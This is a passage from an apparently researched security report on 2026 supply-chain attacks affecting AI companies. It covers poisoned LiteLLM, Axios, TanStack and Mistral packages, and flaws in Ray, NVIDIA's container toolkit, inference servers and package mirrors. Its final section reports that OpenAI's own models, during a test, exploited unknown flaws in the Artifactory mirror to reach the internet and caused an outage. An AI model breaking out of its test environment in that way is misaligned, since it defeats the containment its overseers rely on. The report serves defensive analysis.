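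LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because the company had pinned the packages inside it. Users whose own lockfiles named an older version were also unaffected. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out both malicious ones.

### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits people to produce training data and was reportedly valued at $10 billion in October 2025. TechCrunch reported on 31 March that the company had confirmed a security incident connected with LiteLLM. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), this made Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being hit by the campaign. A spokesperson told The Record that Mercor's security team had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensics experts were helping to investigate.

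TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed or taken customers' or contractors' data, or whether the incident was connected to claims by the extortion gang Lapsus$.

Lapsus$ claimed a much larger theft from Mercor, of hundreds of gigabytes by one report and about four terabytes by another, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published samples that referred to internal Slack messages and what looked like support tickets, along with two videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they are poor evidence of how much, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Australian police later put the theft from TeamPCP's entire campaign at 300 gigabytes or more. Four terabytes from Mercor alone would be more than thirteen times that minimum, though Lapsus$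 may have copied data that the police didn't count.

It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got whatever it had. Fortune (2026) reported that TeamPCP was thought to have recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. The simplest explanation is that the poisoned LiteLLM stole a credential at Mercor and TeamPCP passed it to Lapsus$. This fits the timing, but it is a guess.

The reactions of Mercor's lab customers are much less well documented than the breach itself. Mercor said nothing publicly about customer data, so labs could not tell from its statements whether they had lost anything. If Mercor held the tasks, model answers and grading instructions that a lab had commissioned, a competitor who obtained them could learn what the lab is training its next model to do. Model weights are a less likely loss, because people who write and grade examples don't need a copy of the model.

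A lab can't pin its suppliers' dependencies, and it probably doesn't know what they are. But it can send a contractor only the data needed for the current job, require deletion afterwards, and make sure it can cut off the contractor's accounts at short notice. It could also ask suppliers about waiting periods and stored credentials before signing a contract. Suppliers' promises are hard to check from outside, though, and a supplier with its own subcontractors may not know the full answer.

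### TeamPCP and the arrests

The campaign spread because each theft supplied credentials for the next. According to PyPI, malicious code in a popular package steals the publishing tokens of developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to poison the developers' own packages. Datadog, a monitoring company, traced the campaign from Trivy through npm, the internal GitHub of Trivy's maker Aqua Security, and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. On 27 March it reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, and PyPI quarantined the malicious upload after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

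Two of the companies on that list, Aqua and Checkmarx, sell security tools. If the attackers targeted them deliberately, the choice made sense, because security tools run inside other companies' pipelines.

In August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia with a combined 14 offences over their alleged membership of TeamPCP. Police called them "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026), which also attributes the TanStack attack to the group and names the European Commission and GitHub among its victims. Investigators estimate that the campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Some affected businesses later faced extortion, according to an FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of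 widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). These are allegations, not court findings, and police did not rule out further arrests.

### October: a key removed from view but not revoked

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned the GitHub steps in its pipeline, separated testing from publishing, and adopted Trusted Publishing. An unidentified attacker still published a poisoned version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026, and this time LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it.

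The cause was a mistake made on 27 May, according to the company's own account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). Somebody added a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It was still valid 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it.

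The agent tool needed a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, when a restricted account would have been enough. The owner's token gave the attacker control of every repository, and the attacker soon had two engineers' tokens as well.

LiteLLM's release rules delayed the attacker. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release process approved normally, but failed because few people could approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction. Publishing normally also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get releases and bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen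 and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, so the relaxation probably made the attack harder to notice but wasn't necessary for it.

The sources agree much better on the timing than they do for March. PyPI offered the release from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), but LiteLLM became aware of it only shortly before 13:00, when it was not yet 6 a.m. in California. The poisoned container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

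Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI had blocked the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. An organisation that read the news the next morning and then replaced its keys would have been too late.

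Wiz thought this matched a kind of fraud in which criminals run AI models on other people's cloud accounts and leave them with the bill. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had mainly looked for keys to AI services inside LiteLLM's own systems. So the motive looks commercial, and there is no sign that anyone tried to steal a lab's weights. But the malicious code collected whatever credentials it found, and a thief who found a lab employee's login could sell it to someone with a different motive. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

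Some of the defences that worked in March failed in October. The official container image was safe in March but compromised in October, including the copies tagged "latest" and "main-stable", so a server set to fetch the stable image would have fetched the malicious one. Checking for a valid signature didn't help, because the attacker had used the real release process. Pinning to an older version still worked, as did waiting a day before updating.

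LiteLLM responded by removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation and revoking every token it could find. In November it stopped signing releases with a stored key. It has also announced a private registry, through which it will send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations with access before publishing them. It is doing this because AI agents can now turn a public fix into an attack before users have time to install it. Those organisations would gain time to update, but everyone else would unknowingly run the flawed version a little longer, and attackers would have another registry to poison.

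## What have poisoned packages reached inside OpenAI and Mistral?

In the spring of 2026, two attacks on JavaScript packages ran malicious code on AI labs' machines. The first, on Axios, reached a pipeline that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications. The second, on TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' computers and one developer's computer at Mistral, a French lab, and then spread into packages that Mistral publishes for its customers. The attackers copied some of OpenAI's credentials and probably some of Mistral's source code. Neither company has reported losing weights or finding an intruder in a training run.

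### Axios and the certificate for OpenAI's Mac applications

Axios is a package that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March attackers hijacked its maintainer's npm account and published two poisoned versions, one in the current release series and one in an older one. The Hacker News (2026) reported that both versions pulled in a malicious dependency, which installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, so TeamPCP was apparently not responsible.

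The same day, one of OpenAI's build pipelines downloaded and ran a poisoned version. This pipeline helped sign the company's Mac applications: ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, and two versions of the coding tool Codex.

Before a Mac opens a newly downloaded application, it checks for a valid signature made with a known developer's code-signing certificate. It also checks that Apple has notarised the application, meaning that the developer sent Apple a copy and Apple approved it after an automated malware scan. OpenAI's pipeline had access to the certificate and credentials needed to sign applications and have them notarised. A thief with both could have tried to distribute malware that Macs would accept as ChatGPT.

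OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably failed to copy the certificate. It based this on when the code ran, when the pipeline loaded the certificate, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". These factors suggest that the code had finished before the certificate was loaded, but OpenAI didn't publish the sequence, so outsiders can't check it.

OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway and replaced it, citing caution. That caution was justified, because an unnecessary replacement would only make Mac users install an update they didn't need, whereas a thief could wait months and then use a stolen certificate that OpenAI hadn't replaced.

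OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately, because revocation could also have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of its genuine older applications. Users had until 8 May, 38 days after the attack, to update. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so that a fake application would fail the second check and open only if the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed its past notarisations and found nothing unexpected.

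OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the pipeline's configuration, a floating tag on a ready-made step and no waiting period for new packages. The missing waiting period probably mattered more. Replacing the tag with a commit hash freezes the step's own code, but a step that fetches packages when it runs may still fetch one published an hour ago, whereas a waiting period applies to the packages directly. OpenAI didn't say whether either measure would have been enough alone, or how long the poisoned versions had been available.

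### How TanStack's own pipeline published malware

TanStack's packages help developers build the parts of a website that users see. They are downloaded more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of these packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each package received two malicious versions, a few minutes apart, according to the advisory on GitLab.

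The attackers did this without any maintainer's password. As at Ultralytics, they tampered with a cache that the project's build pipeline reused, which they could do because of how the pipeline handled outsiders' proposed changes. When the release job ran, it loaded the attackers' code from the cache, and that code took the job's publishing credential from the machine's memory. TanStack wrote that "our own CI pipeline stole its own publish token for them", in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

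The credential was short-lived, which would have prevented the second round of the Ultralytics attack. It didn't help TanStack because the attackers were already inside the job when the credential was created.

An outside researcher noticed the malicious releases within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers deprecated them within the hour, and npm removed the files later that evening. Deprecation only attaches a warning to a release, so an automated pipeline that ignored warnings could have kept installing the malicious versions until npm removed them.

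The malicious code looked for credentials. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own report, tells anyone who installed an affected version to replace their credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds, Kubernetes, GitHub, npm and remote logins. The code was also a worm that spread by itself, using any publishing rights it found to poison more packages. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, hit hundreds of packages, including some from Mistral, the automation company UiPath and the search project OpenSearch.

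### Two employees' computers at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on 13 May that the attack had affected two employees' computers on its corporate network. From there, the attackers got into some of the internal source-code repositories the employees could open and copied credentials from them. OpenAI described the credentials as limited and said no other information or code was affected. It didn't say what either employee had been installing, so the malicious package may have been an indirect dependency that neither had heard of.

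The affected repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's products on iOS, macOS and Windows, and also on Android, according to an FAQ on the same page. OpenAI replaced the certificates for all four systems and re-released its applications with new signatures. It called this a precaution and did not say whether the certificates were among the credentials the attackers had copied.

OpenAI had introduced the Mac certificate after the Axios attack, and the deadline for users to switch to it had passed three days before the TanStack attack. Mac users had to update again by 12 June.

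Each change also affected companies that allow only approved applications on their staff's Macs. These companies can identify OpenAI's applications by the certificate's fingerprint or by OpenAI's developer number. According to an OpenAI help page, companies that check the fingerprint need to update their rules, but those that check only the number may not need to do anything, because it hasn't changed. Checking only the number is more convenient, but a fake application signed with a stolen OpenAI certificate would carry the same number.

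OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials. It also said that customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected. Its strongest claim was about the repositories, where it "confirmed" that only credentials had been taken. This is plausible because the malware ran automatically and was built to find credentials, but a human intruder with the same access might well have copied the code too.

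After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up work on three defences: tighter protection of the credentials in its build pipelines, a waiting period for package managers, and software to check the provenance of new packages. It was introducing them in stages, and the two computers did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

A waiting period before installing new releases would have blocked the poisoned ones, which a provenance check would have missed because their provenance was valid. One day would have been ample, since a researcher spotted the releases in under half an hour. But 41 days after the Axios compromise, OpenAI had still not applied the setting to every employee's computer. A company that has to configure each machine separately will miss some of them for a while. Setting the wait on a package mirror avoids this, as long as staff computers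 cannot install packages from anywhere else.

The Axios attack reached a signing certificate in a pipeline, and OpenAI responded partly by protecting credentials in pipelines. The TanStack attack reached certificates in repositories that ordinary staff accounts could read. If OpenAI had kept signing keys out of repositories, it would have avoided at least part of the second certificate replacement.

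### What a valid attestation proves

The poisoned TanStack releases carried genuine provenance attestations. To get an attestation, a build pipeline proves its identity to a signing service, which issues a record tying the package to a repository and a particular run of the pipeline. The attackers' code was running inside TanStack's real release job and could use that job's identity, so the record correctly named TanStack's repository and pipeline.

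Such a record is good evidence of which pipeline built a package. It doesn't prove that everything in the package came from the named source code, because a pipeline may also use caches and downloads. It also doesn't show that a maintainer meant to publish the release, or that anyone had read the code.

Adventures in Nodeland argued that provenance would also have failed against the poisoned Axios release. That would be true only if the attacker had enough access to the project on GitHub to run its pipeline, because the maintainer's npm account alone could not have produced an attestation from that pipeline. The Hacker News mentions only the npm account. OpenAI's new provenance checks might therefore have stopped the Axios release, if Axios normally published attestations for comparison, but they would have accepted TanStack's.

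A more demanding check is to rebuild the package from the named source code on a clean machine, without the project's cache, and compare the result with the published file. This would probably have exposed the TanStack releases. But many packages do not come out identical every time, so the comparison can produce false alarms, and a lab with thousands of dependencies could hardly investigate them all by hand.

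Malicious releases continued after the May attack. On 28 August the security company Socket reported ten more, all of a tool called OpenAPI React Query Codegen and all with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes them to the same campaign. Two days earlier, Australian police had arrested the two alleged TeamPCP members, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The arrests could not stop other people from using the worm, which TeamPCP had made freely available in May. The group had also offered $1,000 in a contest for attacks that used it, so other people may have been behind the August releases.

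### Mistral's poisoned packages

Mistral publishes software development kits (SDKs), packages that customers install so that their own programs can use its models. On the night of 11 May, poisoned versions appeared on npm, and around two hours later another appeared on PyPI. In a security advisory, Mistral (2026) attributed them to an automated worm from the TanStack attack. The company's investigation found one affected developer device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The worm presumably used publishing rights that it found through that device, though the advisory doesn't describe this step.

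The npm and PyPI versions were each available for about three hours. The nine npm versions were harmless because their code referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked, running on Linux as soon as a program loaded the package and collecting credentials from the usual places. Since most servers run Linux, it was better suited to reaching customers' servers than their developers' Macs and Windows laptops.

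Hunt.io, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, found that the Python malware in Mistral's package could take credentials from running containers as well as copy passwords. It also had fallback routes for sending data out, so blocking one address would not have contained it. The Hacker News also reports that on machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, the malware had a one-in-six chance of deleting every file it could reach. There is no report that this happened at a lab, but the malware could have done serious damage on a machine with write access to training data or checkpoints.

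Mistral was a victim of this attack, and its official Python package carried the worm's payload, so a company that had never installed TanStack could have received it from Mistral. The advisory also listed package mirrors, caches and container images as places where customers should check for the bad versions.

### The offer of 450 repositories

Within days, someone using TeamPCP's name offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a criminal forum. The post advertised about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, and for future projects. The seller asked for $25,000, negotiable, and said they would sell to only one buyer, which could be Mistral. They threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week.

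Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that the post included no samples or technical proof. The post did list names of supposed repositories, such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which looked plausible for an AI company.

Mistral's advisory to customers doesn't mention any of this, and TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* called the claims unverified. But according to TechRadar and ForkLog, Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a system for managing its code. TechRadar reports that Mistral also said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were untouched.

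The two statements are compatible only if a code-management system doesn't count as "global infrastructure". Someone who read only the advisory would have concluded that the damage stopped at one developer's computer. There may be an innocent explanation, because Mistral's *Security advisories* page is for events that can require customers to act, and customers could do nothing about stolen source code.

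TeamPCP probably did copy a large number of repositories. Mistral confirmed the break-in to the system that held them, and the group's numbers were roughly right in another case that month. Press reports put its theft from GitHub at about 4,000 internal repositories, and Sophos gives a figure of about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. On 17 September, somebody advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum again. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied any intrusion. Days later, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked a lot like May's leak. If so, Mistral's denial of a new breach may be accurate, and the May theft produced real files.

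The number of stolen repositories is a poor guide to their value, because some may already be public. The security company CrowdSec learned on 16 September that somebody had taken its source code in May. It confirmed the headline figure of 300 repositories, but more than 130 of them were already public. CrowdSec (2026) does not link the theft to TeamPCP. Mistral's 450 repositories may also include public code, and one name on the seller's list, "xformers", is also the name of an open-source library from Meta. CrowdSec's four-month delay in discovering the theft is also a reason for caution about quick investigations such as Mistral's, which closed on 14 May, three days after the attack.

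The archive was too small to contain a large model's weights. It held five gigabytes across 450 repositories, an average of 11 megabytes each, which is normal for source code. Even a small model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so its training code and methods may be worth more to a competitor than a copy of a finished model. The seller claimed to have some of that code. Mistral's assurance that its core repositories were safe is the only public evidence on whether the archive contained the valuable training material.

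Some later accounts left out the uncertainty. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, states as fact that hackers stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data. But the seller had advertised code *for* training, and TechRadar's and Hackread's reports don't mention training data.

### Other labs

Two Anthropic incidents from the same spring are easy to confuse with these attacks. Anthropic published Claude Code's source on the day of the Axios attack because of its own packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Davies (2026) wrote for Euronews that in April, unauthorised users reportedly gained access through a third-party vendor to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Such access is different from copying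 the model's weights, and Davies doesn't mention a poisoned package. Anthropic appears to screen its dependencies, since Socket, which sells tools for that purpose, presents the company as a customer.

This evidence does not show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI installed the poisoned versions of Axios or TanStack. OpenAI and Mistral wrote only about themselves, and a package's maintainers cannot see who installs it. Both companies also needed their customers to act, so they had to disclose the incidents, but a lab that lost only one researcher's cloud key could have replaced it without telling anyone.

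A missed update arguably let outsiders further into OpenAI than either poisoned package did. In June, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI's user forum through a known flaw in an image library. A fix had been available for about a year. They then used a fault in OpenAI's login system to get into an employee's account and the company's internal GitHub. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026).

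### Who reported what

Nearly everything known about the damage at OpenAI and Mistral comes from the companies themselves. They have the logs, so they are the best-informed sources, but they also have reason to present the damage as small. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm after each attack but didn't name it in either disclosure. Mistral's advisory mentions no outside investigator.

The TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs went further, giving Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit after finishing its own investigation on 27 May. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), published on 23 June, found that the attackers had not got beyond the company's GitHub environment. An audit that the victim pays for isn't fully independent either, but Mandiant could at least have contradicted the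 company's first account.

In the table, "time available" means how long people could install the poisoned versions.

| Incident | Entry point | Time available | Assets reached | Assets reported safe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios at OpenAI | Pipeline for signing Mac applications | Not stated | A job with access to the Mac certificate, which the attackers probably failed to copy | User data, systems, intellectual property, published software | OpenAI |
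| TanStack at OpenAI | Two employees' computers | Under an hour until deprecation; npm removed the files that evening | Some source repositories, which held signing certificates; attackers copied credentials | Customer data, production systems, intellectual property, published software | OpenAI; times from Rescana |
| TanStack at Mistral, advisory | One developer's computer | About three hours each for Mistral's npm and PyPI versions | Mistral's own SDK packages | "Global infrastructure" | Mistral |
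| TanStack at Mistral, press statement | Not stated | "A brief period" | A code-management system and SDK packages | Core repositories, hosted services, user data, research and testing environments | Mistral, relayed by TechRadar |
| TanStack at Mistral, seller's claim | Not stated | Not stated | About 450 repositories, 5 gigabytes | None mentioned | Forum post, described by Hackread |

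## How exposed are training clusters, inference servers and package mirrors?

Most of the attacks described so far began when somebody slipped malicious code into a package. Legitimate software can also let attackers in through accidental flaws. Researchers have found serious flaws in programs that schedule training jobs, connect containers to graphics chips, answer users' requests and supply machines with packages.

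Most of these flaws are in tools that a frontier lab may or may not use. For a few tools, a lab or the tool's maker has publicly confirmed that the lab uses them, although the lab's settings or network might still make a particular flaw harmless. The strongest evidence is a confirmed break-in to a lab's system through the flaw. Across clusters, inference servers and package mirrors, there is one well-documented case, in which the lab's own AI models broke in.

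### Ray and its missing login

Ray is an open-source program that divides a researcher's Python job into pieces and runs them on the machines in a cluster. Anyscale, co-founded by one of Ray's creators, maintains it. For years Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach its control page over the network could run any code on the cluster and use whatever data, credentials and models the cluster's jobs were using.

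Security researchers published the missing login as one of five flaws in November 2023. Anyscale soon fixed the other four, but wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code, so operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It also feared that a login would make users careless about network security, but promised to add one in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

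The argument is sound for operators with a closed network, but many did not have one. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign against Ray to between September 2023 and March 2024, with victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. That campaign was the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a second campaign, which had been running since September 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign*, Oligo also found more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone could reach from the internet, though that figure may include servers that were never broken into.

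The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and some of the clusters they took over had thousands of machines. They also obtained database and cloud credentials. Some machines held the victims' custom models, and one server contained 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data sheets. SecurityWeek doesn't report that anybody copied the models, but an intruder who controls a machine can presumably copy what is on it. This is therefore the closest public case to theft of weights through cluster software. The victims SecurityWeek describes are startups, research organisations and other AI users, and it names no frontier lab.

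Ray got its first built-in login in November 2025, an option to require a secret token with every request (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). Someone had to switch the feature on after installing the new version, and that was still true nine months later, although Anyscale was working towards turning it on by default. A scanner that checks only version numbers would therefore report an up-to-date Ray cluster as safe even if its login was switched off.

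The release that introduced tokens also fixed a flaw that affected developers' own computers. If a developer was running Ray locally and opened a malicious web page, the page could run commands on that computer, and a firewall around the training cluster would not have prevented it. Anyscale released the fix on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, 264 days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) told users to look for old versions in lockfiles, container images and long-running research notebooks. Pinning can keep a flawed version in use there after people have forgotten about it.

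A frontier lab is unlikely to leave a training cluster open to the internet. It has more reason to worry about the cluster's internal network, where, as Saglam notes, every machine and service is in effect authorised to submit work. A poisoned package on one of those machines could therefore take over the whole cluster without exploiting any flaw. Switching on the token would make this harder but not impossible, because machines that submit jobs have to store the token, and the malware in the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks searched for stored credentials.

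### NVIDIA's incomplete fix

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets programs inside containers use the company's graphics chips. A container is supposed to isolate its program from the rest of the machine, called the host, and from other containers on it. A flaw in the toolkit, rated 9 out of 10 for severity, let a specially made container break out and take over the host. On a shared machine, the attacker could then read other users' data and copy their models.

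NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024. SecurityWeek's *Trend Micro Flags Incomplete Nvidia Patch That Leaves AI Containers Exposed* reported that researchers at the security company Trend Micro later found the fix incomplete. Versions up to 1.17.3 were still vulnerable, and version 1.17.4 was vulnerable only if the operator had turned on a particular optional feature. The security company Wiz independently found the same bypass, according to its database entry, which is partly machine-written. Wiz had estimated that the original flaw threatened more than 35% of cloud environments with NVIDIA graphics chips.

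A team that installed the September fix on the day it came out was still exposed, though its records would have shown the problem as solved. The team needed a second update, but couldn't have known that until somebody tested the first. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed and fixed another critical flaw in the toolkit. According to Wiz's entry, CISA had not listed that flaw as exploited. The reports on the incomplete September fix describe what an attacker could do, but they don't describe any actual attack.

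To use the toolkit flaw against a lab, an attacker would first have to get the lab to run a container the attacker had prepared. The flaw matters most at cloud companies that rent the same machine to several customers, because they routinely run strangers' containers. A lab that rents whole machines for its own training jobs is less exposed, but it could still download a poisoned container image from a public source and run it. Labs also use containers to confine untrusted code, including code written by their models, and a flaw that lets code escape its container weakens that protection.

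### Copied code in inference servers

A large model often runs on several chips or machines at once, so the parts of an inference server must exchange messages. Oligo Security found that one of Meta's AI frameworks accepted these messages over the network without checking who sent them, and processed them in a way that let the sender run code. Meta quickly issued a fix. Oligo then checked other inference software and found nearly the same unsafe code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The Hacker News (2025) also lists Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve.

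The projects had different maintainers, and several belonged to different companies. In at least a few cases, the explanation was that developers had copied entire files from one project and adapted them for another.

Dependency scanners can miss flaws in copied code, because a lockfile records which packages a program installs but not which files a developer pasted in from elsewhere. When Meta fixed its framework, a scanner could have warned the framework's users, but the fix would not have triggered a warning for users of vLLM. Nor would it have triggered one for a lab that had copied a file from an open-source inference server into its own. Writing software in-house reduces the number of listed dependencies, but it may not remove their flaws.

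By November 2025, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their servers, and vLLM had switched its default to a newer engine without the problem. SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve still had none. Oligo found unsafe code but did not show that an attacker had used it against a lab.

An operator can protect the channel between a server's parts by blocking outsiders from it, but can't protect the part that handles users' requests this way, because users have to be able to reach it. In November 2025 vLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw through which a user's request could crash the server and possibly run code on it. In August 2025 Wiz disclosed three flaws in another inference server, NVIDIA's Triton, that an outsider could combine to take over a server without logging in, then copy its models, read users' data or alter its answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws that month, and at the time there was no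 sign that anyone had used them.

Keeping an inference server current takes a lot of work. vLLM releases a new version about every two weeks, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, so a server kept on the same version for three months is about six versions behind. Each new version may change a model's speed or accuracy, which gives the operator a reason to test it first.

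Ordinary security scanners are also poor at spotting outdated AI software. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. The scanners' databases often lack entries for new programs such as vLLM and Ray. AI projects also number their versions irregularly (the inference program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as "b7824"), so a scanner can't always tell which of two versions is older. And many scanners look for the classic flaws of websites, whereas the typical problem with AI software is a service that anyone can use without logging in. Yang and colleagues were presenting their own scanner, so they had an interest in finding existing ones inadequate, but the history of Ray fits their last point well.

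### Which labs run this software

Of these tools, Ray has the strongest evidence of use by labs. *Ray Summit 2026* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers from Microsoft AI said at Anyscale's August 2026 conference that they run data generation, pretraining and reinforcement learning on Ray. They had measured its performance with up to 32,000 worker processes. NVIDIA used Ray to coordinate more than 3,000 graphics chips in training its model Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) lists xAI and Thinking Machines among the companies presenting their uses of Ray at the 2025 conference. OpenAI has disclosed that it used Ray for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is unclear whether it still does.

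Ray's promoters published most of this, and they have a reason to advertise famous users, but the accounts from the users' own engineers are still good evidence that the labs ran the software. Those accounts don't show whether a lab's clusters require a token or which machines can reach them. Labs also change the software. Microsoft AI, for example, replaced one of Ray's communication components with its own because the standard one was too slow at that scale, and outside researchers may never look for flaws in the replacement.

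| Software | Labs on record as users | Repair | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, missing login | Microsoft AI, NVIDIA, xAI, Thinking Machines; OpenAI in the past | Optional token since November 2025 | Yes, since September 2023; no frontier lab named |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | None confirmed | September 2024, then a second fix | Published as research |
| vLLM, copied code | DeepSeek builds on vLLM | Newer engine became the default | Published as research |
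| SGLang, copied code | Periodic Labs | Incomplete in November 2025 | Published as research |
| NVIDIA Triton | None confirmed | August 2025 | None known at disclosure |

Periodic Labs is a startup that trains AI for scientific research and isn't a frontier lab in the usual sense. It is in the table because Wang lists SGLang as part of the company's software.

### The package mirror as a target

A package mirror lets a lab keep machines offline and screen new releases, but it is also a very attractive target. It must connect to the internet, and many of the lab's machines must connect to it, including those the lab trusts least. Someone who takes control of the mirror may gain a way out of a closed network and a way to send altered packages into it.

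OpenAI's closed test environment used Artifactory, a widely used mirror program made by the software company JFrog. In the confirmed compromise, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's own models exploited previously unknown flaws in this mirror and reached the internet. This shows that an intruder with enough skill and computing time could find usable flaws in the lab's mirror from inside. An outside attacker would first have needed access to that environment, which the models had from the start.

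OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which announced fixes for all customers on 27 July. ToolsLib (2026) lists eight flaws from OpenAI's evaluations, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* says that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine. JFrog's security advisories list 13 Artifactory flaws dated 27 July, another 25 dated 12 August, four dated 25 August and one dated 28 August.

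That makes 43 published flaws in about a month, compared with 20 on the same list for the preceding period, back to December 2021. The flaws had probably been there for some time, and were found because people and AI models had started examining Artifactory much more closely. Other mirror software that nobody has examined as closely may well have a similar number of undiscovered flaws.

Several of the August flaws affected a mirror's ability to protect machines from poisoned packages. According to JFrog, one of them let someone without a login get the mirror to store untrusted package content, which the mirror could then have delivered to those machines. The Stack, a technology news site, identifies a flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape as one that JFrog rated "medium". If that is right, a team that rushed to fix only "high" and "critical" flaws would have left it unpatched.

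### "Fully patched" in under two days

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents OpenAI's response as an example for others to follow. It states that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't identify that event.

OpenAI's researchers gave a timeline at a security conference in August, which the news site Axios (unrelated to the JavaScript package) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The models first exploited a flaw in Artifactory on 26 May. In early July they overloaded the mirror and caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. By 6 July it had patched the flaw that the models were using. JFrog's claim of two days is accurate if its "first security event" is the incident that Axios dates to 4 July, but the repair took 41 days counting from the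 first exploitation.

OpenAI discovered the problem because of the outage, so a quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed for longer.

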